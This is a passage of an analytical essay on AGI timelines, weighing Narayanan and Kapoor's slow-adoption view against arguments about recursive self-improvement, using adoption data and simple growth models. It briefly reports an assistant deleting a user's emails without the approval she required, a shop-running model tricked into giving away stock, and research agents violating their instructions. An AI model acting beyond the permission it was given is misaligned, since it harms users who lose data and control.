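He also doubted that better reasoning could make up for a poor grasp of context. He tests new models by playing rock-paper-scissors with them and letting the model go first, so he sees its choice and wins every time. When he asks why he is so good at the game, models answer, for example, that he must be good at reading robot minds. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered that he was picking moves to counter its own, but it still confused taking turns with choosing at the same time.

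Cotra thought that unreliability might come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from little data. Improving these could make AI more reliable in many jobs at once, without years of practice in each. Narayanan thought reliability would most likely take a long time, but accepted that this was "not logically required". The claim that AGI is not near is therefore a forecast about how well learning will transfer, which experiments can test.

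He said he would be most convinced if developers working purely or mostly in a lab produced any real-world ability, such as driving or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to a client. He would also change his view considerably if, in 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that people wanted to use it.

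Some evidence for transfer appeared the same month. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, released π0.5, a model that controls robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes they have never been in. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of its training came from mobile robots doing household chores. The rest came from sources such as other robots and the web. But the company still had to collect about 400 hours of data from mobile robots, and the robots often failed. Waymo has since moved toward the convincing simulations that Narayanan asked about. In February 2026, it described a simulator, built on a Google DeepMind model, that can show Waymo's driving software a tornado or an elephant in the road. Outsiders can't easily tell how much driving on real streets this has saved.

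Something close to the personal assistant arrived in early 2026. OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger, connects a language model to its user's email, calendar and files, and many people adopted it within weeks. It doesn't fully meet Narayanan's condition, because setting it up safely takes technical skill. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw summarized the conversation to save space, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails, and she ran to her computer to stop it.

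In this case, skills failed to transfer from an easy setting to a messy one, as Narayanan expected. But somebody found the problem in a few weeks of ordinary use, and programmers could fix it for every user at once, for example by storing such instructions outside the conversation. Progress of this kind requires real-world practice, but it doesn't have to take 12 years.

Anthropic tried something harder in 2025, when it had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold some items below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and lost money. A second trial later that year went better, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Wall Street Journal journalists still persuaded the model running a similar vending machine to give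 away its stock, including a PlayStation. The model had been trained on many books that discuss bargaining, but it had much less practice with customers who were trying to trick it. The improvement took only months, though partly because people had studied the first trial's failures and designed procedures to prevent them.

### Crowding into one method

Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining premise is about the search for new methods. In slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, they list "herding" as a speed limit on invention. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they say AI researchers might be particularly bad at finding new paradigms compared with other scientists.

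There is some evidence that AI research has narrowed. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured how evenly AI papers are spread across topics and found that this diversity had stopped growing. It also found that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Crowding may also be a general problem in large fields. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers and found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to already famous papers, and new work has more trouble getting noticed.

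AI tools could make this worse. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* warns of "hypernormal science", in which researchers get better at prediction within existing theories and worse at asking new kinds of questions. Its example is James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations for electricity and magnetism implied waves that nobody had detected. An AI system trained on the measurements available at the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without leading anyone to radio.

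On the other side, Transformer reports that researchers are betting billions of dollars on alternatives to scaling. For instance, Yann LeCun's new company raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build models that learn from the physical world. That is far less than the largest technology companies spend on data centers, but new methods have often started small. The group behind AlexNet used two graphics cards. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, estimated that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000, and that this will fall to about $30,000 in five years. If that is right, university groups could soon test many unfashionable ideas at this scale.

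Crowding also doesn't necessarily mean a long wait for the next method. If researchers have overlooked good ideas, that method may already exist in a paper that few people have read, as neural networks did for much of the 1990s, and it could spread quickly once somebody showed that it worked. But even people in the field can find it hard to recognize such a method. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, recalls leaving a doctoral program in AI in 2016 because deep learning seemed like a fad.

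### How long a new method might take

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a common skeptical argument that AGI would require fundamental discoveries, that there is no evidence they are about to happen, and that they could easily take many decades. The discoveries could take that long, but the history of the ladder doesn't show that they will.

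The latest rungs came closer together than the earlier ones, though this depends on which events one counts. The first set of dates in the table below marks early demonstrations, with deep learning dated from a 1989 network that read handwritten zip codes. The second set marks the works that Narayanan and Kapoor cite and, for the later rungs, the best-known early systems.

| Rung | Early demonstration | Years since the last | Cited work or best-known system | Years since the last |
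|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | 1890 | | 1894 | |
| Programmable computers | 1944 | 54 | 1944 | 50 |
| Stored-program computers | 1948 | 4 | 1964 | 20 |
| Machine learning | 1958 | 10 | 1999 | 35 |
| Deep learning | 1989 | 31 | 2012 | 13 |
| Pretrained models | 2018 | 29 | 2018 | 6 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 2021 | 3 | 2022 | 4 |
| Reasoning models and agents | 2024 | 3 | 2024 | 2 |

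The first set of dates shows a climb that was fast in the 1940s and 1950s, slow for the next 60 years, and then fast again. The second shows one that has sped up almost continuously. The last gaps may also be short because we divide recent progress more finely. Someone drawing the ladder in 2060 might put everything from 2018 to 2024 on one rung called "language models". In that case, we would have climbed one rung since 2012 and none in the last eight years.

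Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, uses the dates differently in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take. His answer relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years so far can expect to last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

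a / (a + t)

Alexander uses the reasoning that Gott applied to processes observed at a random moment. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that no equally important advance arrives within the next three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, and the chance that one does is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years. He concludes that even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm shouldn't rule out the late 2020s or early 2030s. He thinks the true waits are probably shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

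This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that AGI is far away just because it needs a new method. But the estimate depends heavily on the size of the missing advance. The formula gives a 53% chance of another advance like the transformer within ten years, and a 38% chance of another like deep learning. If AGI needs both, and they arrive independently, the chance falls to 20%. If it needs something as basic as the perceptron, which is 68 years old, the chance is 13%. Nobody knows which of these is missing, so the formula replaces uncertainty about the number of rungs with uncertainty about their size.

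Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that only one major discovery may be left. He thinks there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and points to the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. If he is right, someone looking at the ladder might see no sign of AGI until the year it arrived. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, as birds showed that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. It is less clear that the brain shows the core to be simple or easy to find.

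Alexander also expects little delay if language models stop improving. He says the leading companies already have proposals for new paradigms and will try them all once scaling stops working. Since they own enormous numbers of chips, they could train a new kind of model at full size almost immediately. Transformers took five years to get from invention to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up. His view has some support from 2024, when making models larger began to help less and OpenAI had reasoning models ready. But that is only one case, and when interest in perceptrons collapsed after 1969, researchers had other proposals to try, including expert systems, and none led to a quick recovery.

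A new method may also work badly at first. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten considered an agent that learns continually but needs 100 times as many examples as a person. If a new employee learns a task from five or ten demonstrations, the agent would need 500 to 1,000, which the reader thought unworkable. Such an agent would put continual learning on the ladder but replace few employees. It might improve quickly, as language models did after GPT-3, or slowly, as driverless cars did after 1995.

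### From slow invention to slow adoption

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor based their slow timeline on how long people and institutions take to change how they work, and no longer on limits to AI capabilities.

The evidence for slow adoption is better than the evidence about how many rungs remain, since researchers can observe adoption directly. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The World Bank slides cite estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. According to the slides, this does not seem to be because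 anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists outperform AI.

If so, radiology shows that the number of people who still have jobs is a poor guide to what AI can do. It also shows why pointing to slow adoption doesn't support the original claim, which was about methods. Adoption can be slow whichever rung of the ladder AI has reached, including the top. Slow adoption alone might keep AGI distant under OpenAI's definition, but not under one based on abilities.

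Slow adoption could still delay new methods if AI has to learn on the job. According to the World Bank slides, learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing, so adoption limits the speed of innovation. A hospital that won't let an agent near its patients also won't supply the experience the agent needs to improve. But the strength of this effect depends on transfer, the question Cotra raised. If practice in simulations and a few willing companies is enough, the hospital's caution will delay its own use of AI but not anyone else's progress.

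The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument that AI will affect jobs slowly but is much more worried about its dangers. In a reply from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that jobs and dangers need different arguments, because an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organization to change how it works. Their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks would therefore learn little from how slowly hospitals and law firms buy software, and would still need to know how soon more capable models will exist.

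## Could AI that does AI research make the climb sudden?

How soon more capable models arrive depends partly on who does the research. The calculations so far assume that people search for each new rung, at a rate that stays fixed or changes slowly. If AI systems took over the search, each rung they found could make them better at finding the next. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

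In its loosest sense, the term covers any technology that helps to improve itself, including a lathe that cuts parts for better lathes. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it only for AI that can fully build its own successor, which they say has not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a gradual climb starts from the loose sense, while their critics mostly worry about AI that meets the strict one.

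### Compilers, cloud services and generated code

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that programmers have used computers to speed up computing research for decades. Cloud services came after compilers and let programmers set up a server with a few clicks instead of hours of work, as Timothy B. Lee explains in Understanding AI. Language models now turn English instructions into code, though imperfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could not have reached its present stage without this automation, so they see AI that helps build AI as a continuation of it.

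Lee adds that Meta's programmers used older Llama models to generate training data for Llama 3.1. He expects "smooth acceleration", with no sudden jump when a company reaches AGI. He suggests that by then companies may have automated so much of their research that AGI can't speed it up much further.

The history is right, but that last step doesn't follow. Suppose a new method takes 100 hours of researchers' time, and machines take over a share a of the work and do it instantly. The same staff can then develop

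1 / (1 − a)

times as many methods. If machines do half the work, output doubles. At 90% it is ten times as high, and at 99% a hundred times. A laboratory that has automated 90% of its research may seem to have little left to gain, but the remaining tenth is holding back everything else. Chips and slow experiments would probably set a limit long before output rose a hundredfold, but that is a separate argument from the one about compilers.

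Compilers never got researchers near the top of this range, because people still had to decide what to program and work out whether it was a good idea. Each new tool therefore gave them a limited gain. This precedent is a good guide to the effect of AI only while people still do part of the work.

### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In "AGI is not a milestone", their AI as Normal Technology essay on definitions of AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that any capability threshold would bring sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the war and world politics soon afterward. They don't expect AGI to be as easy to recognize or to have such quick effects.

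To show why people might not recognize AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a system built like OpenAI's o3 but far more competent. It always finds the right web page, and it can download and run whatever code a task requires. It would play chess at a superhuman level by downloading a chess program. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it. Other businesses would learn very little from a company's announcement that it had built such a system.

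Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument about slow adoption would hold even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. They point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3% and was remarkable for lasting so many decades. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, because a lead of a few months matters little if putting AI to use takes decades. Hundreds of thousands of people know how AI works, and most of them work at private companies, which can't keep secrets for long. Chinese developers were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones when the essay came out.

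Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI already does a significant part of AI research, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more of this work, won't necessarily speed up progress without limit. Researchers still need real-world data, computing power and money, and they still crowd around popular ideas. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong and that there might then be some discontinuity in AI's effects, so they say people need early warning systems. They also note that AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement.

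That last possibility weakens the rest of the essay. AI research is one occupation, so a system could become good enough at it while still failing at travel booking and nursing. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right that AGI is not the moment to watch for, but there would be an earlier one. The argument that small leads don't matter would also be weaker. A six-month lead is unimportant at the normal pace of progress, but not if automated AI researchers make several years of progress in that time.

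### The AI Futures Project's reply

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues responded to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. They expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years, and think the resulting models would exceed most of the limits people infer from today's systems.

Driverless cars took two decades to develop, although teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Alexander and his colleagues attribute the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example, rather than to driving itself. They see no reason why AI's data efficiency should stay where it is or stop at the human level. They make the same point about knowledge of society. People have a few hundred million conversations with ChatGPT every day, and a sufficiently efficient learner might get a good deal out of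 them.

They also think that slow adoption hardly matters inside an AI company. A hospital might take years to approve a research agent, but the company that built it is lightly regulated, knows how to use it, and can start immediately. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says participants in a workshop there agreed that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, but not on how quickly AI research would become automated or how much difference this would make. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* gives reasons to expect AI software research to be automated more suddenly than chip production: software research happens entirely on computers, its tasks vary less, and developers can get plenty of data, some of it from experts who already work for them.

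The reply is weakest on how the loop starts. Learning efficiently from a few examples is one of the abilities today's models lack, and it may be the next rung. Alexander and his colleagues can't assume that AI systems have this ability before they discover how to achieve it. Their forecast requires systems built with present methods, which need a lot of data, to be good enough at research to find better methods.

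If AI systems can do the work of human researchers, the history of the ladder becomes a poor guide to how quickly the next rungs will come. Whether one counts a rung every 22 years or every four, those are rates for human researchers, who need about two decades of education and are never very numerous. A company can run ten times as many copies of a model as soon as it has the chips. Similarly, the speed of earlier hand counts would not have predicted how quickly clerks tallied the 1890 US census, because they had tabulating machines by then.

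To see how much this could change, suppose the average wait for the next rung is ten years and each new rung speeds up the search for the one after it. These numbers are illustrative, like the ones used for random arrivals.

| Effect of each rung on the speed of the search | Average time to climb 3 rungs | Average time to climb 10 rungs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 100 years |
| 10% faster | 27 years | 68 years |
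| Twice as fast | 17.5 years | 20 years |

In the last row, the waits are 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, which never add up to more than 20 years. The number of remaining rungs was the largest unknown in the argument about predictability, but in this case it has little effect on the total wait. Someone who feels safe because many rungs remain is assuming that the early ones will do little to speed up the search.

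But later rungs may be harder to find. If each takes twice as much searching as the last, doubling the speed of research only keeps the wait at ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor give some evidence for this in their 2025 essay. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet the transformer has been the dominant design for most of a decade, so more research doesn't clearly produce new central ideas sooner. On the other hand, AI agents don't have careers to risk on unfashionable ideas, and a company could have a thousand of them each try a different one.

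### A smooth climb can be fast

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a "singular, discontinuous moment". Alexander and his colleagues also expect no discontinuity, but they think continuous progress can still be steep. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimeter away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

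Suppose a laboratory's research speeds up by 10% every month. In the first month, it makes one month's worth of progress at the old pace, in the second 1.1 months' worth, and so on. No month differs much from the one before, and an employee might never notice a turning point. Yet the first year brings 1.8 years of progress at the old pace, the second 5.6 years, and the third 17.6 years, for a total of 25 years of progress in three years. Since 2012, a new rung has been added about every four years, so 25 years of progress at that rate would add six.

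Gradual progress therefore gives people a warning only if it is slow compared with the time they need to react. If research sped up by 10% each month, a law that takes two years to pass would take effect after more than seven years of progress at the old pace. Whether this will happen depends on what causes the speedup. A company can keep it going by buying chips and hiring people, but only for a while. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires the models themselves to speed up the research.

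### Bottlenecks outside the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the September 2025 guide to their views in AI as Normal Technology that they rarely discuss recursive self-improvement because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also believe the field is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and say they have since found more unsolved research problems than they expected.

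The part about deployment and the evidence on slow adoption have no bearing on how quickly anyone finds the next rung. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that people often assume faster improvement in models means faster change in the economy.

The part of Narayanan and Kapoor's framework about building AI does bear on the climb. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes the framework as saying that the early stages of a technology can advance only with feedback from the later ones, so invention depends on people using the products. The history of some rungs supports this. OpenAI needed contractors for instruction tuning, and most of the requests used in the tuning came from customers already using its models. Pretraining needed a web that people had spent decades filling for other reasons. But researchers worked out backpropagation without any customers, and DeepSeek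 trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check.

The next rung could be of either kind. If it is continual learning, researchers could probably invent a method using simulated jobs, but they would need real workplaces to find out how well it held up over a year. Outside bottlenecks like this might delay the rung by months or years. Among outside bottlenecks, only the supply of chips and electricity limits how fast researchers can find methods in general, because all research on large models needs both.

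In a footnote to the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The admission is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the issue isn't a crux. If outside bottlenecks were certain to keep limiting progress however AI changed its own design, achieving recursive self-improvement would be no reason to doubt the thesis.

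### How much AI research AI does

There was little to measure when the guide appeared, but a year later companies were publishing figures, nearly all about themselves. Favaro and Clark reported that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can write a lot of code to test a bad idea. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's and human researchers' decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

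In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so errors in judging who led a project could affect the whole series. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent. Even if the work that Claude led had taken no human time, the same staff could have done only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times as much. To double their output, Claude would have to lead about half the work. This estimate is rough, because supervising takes time and Claude also helps with projects that people lead. But it makes the unchanged pace weak evidence against a later acceleration. If Claude's share reached 90%, the formula would give a tenfold increase, and the share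 has risen by about 25 percentage points in six months.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

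Finding a new rung is not a well-defined task, and the best outside test of open-ended research had a less encouraging result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't have memorized the answers or looked them up. The agents ran in lightly modified general-purpose harnesses, and the papers' original authors reviewed their work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. The logs showed recurring failures, including agents violating their instructions.

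Two papers are a very small sample. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, so a rejection doesn't put the agents below most human researchers. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have been hard to please. Still, the agents failed at judging what is worth doing, which is the part of the work that matters most for the ladder. Many people in 2011 could have programmed a neural network on a graphics card if told to, but it took judgment to see that the result would be worth having.

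### Whether the loop can sustain itself

None of these figures shows whether AI contributes enough to research for progress to keep speeding up on its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how large that contribution would have to be. They avoid the disputed term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without more human researchers or chips.

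Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, so that a developer who doubles A needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of capability. Let E be the percentage by which yearly improvements in A increase when A itself is 1% higher. There are three cases:

- If E is less than 1, improvements become smaller in proportion to A, and growth slows down even though AI is helping.
- If E is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.
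- If E is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating.

E includes both the help that researchers get from better AI and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In this model it might not, because even AI that did all the research could produce smaller and smaller gains.

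Cunningham and colleagues quantify the loop using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They estimate that raising A by 1% raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually raises A by 1%, because both roughly tripled each year in their data. If a model scores one point higher and this makes research 15% more productive, A eventually rises by about 15%, which raises the next model's score by 15 × 0.065, or about one point. So 15% is the threshold at which each one-point gain leads to another of the same size.

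Their estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. At 15% a point, their productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

At 9%, each point leads to a little over half a point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. A point from outside the loop, such as from new chips, eventually becomes a bit more than two. This is the same sum as in the argument about ideas that lead to further ideas, with r a little under 0.6. Such a loop speeds up progress but dies out without new inputs. Nathan Lambert describes something similar in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects coding assistants to bring a year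 or more of rapid progress but questions whether models can then keep accelerating it on their own.

The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain because both figures may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate behind the 9% very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put AI's benefit at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point. The 15% threshold assumes that A triples each year, but a newer estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has it growing tenfold. If A grew tenfold while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

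The average can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% a point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They would like companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labor, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

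Capability scores alone can't show whether a self-improvement loop sustains itself. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that it does. Scores can rise quickly because companies are buying chips. A loop can also be self-sustaining for some time before anyone notices, because a better model helps with research only after its developers have trained and deployed it.

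Even a loop that passed the threshold might do so only for certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would then speed up briefly and stop until somebody improved the other part. They expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster, and least with new designs, which researchers can often judge only after long and expensive training runs. By one estimate they cite, experiments already took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models took only 10%.

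This outcome would best support Narayanan and Kapoor's picture. AI would increasingly refine the methods of the current rung and benchmark scores would rise quickly, but people would still have to find the next rung. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an outcome that would count against the picture. A system searching only for better scores might come across a method that lets models learn efficiently on the job, which would be a new rung.
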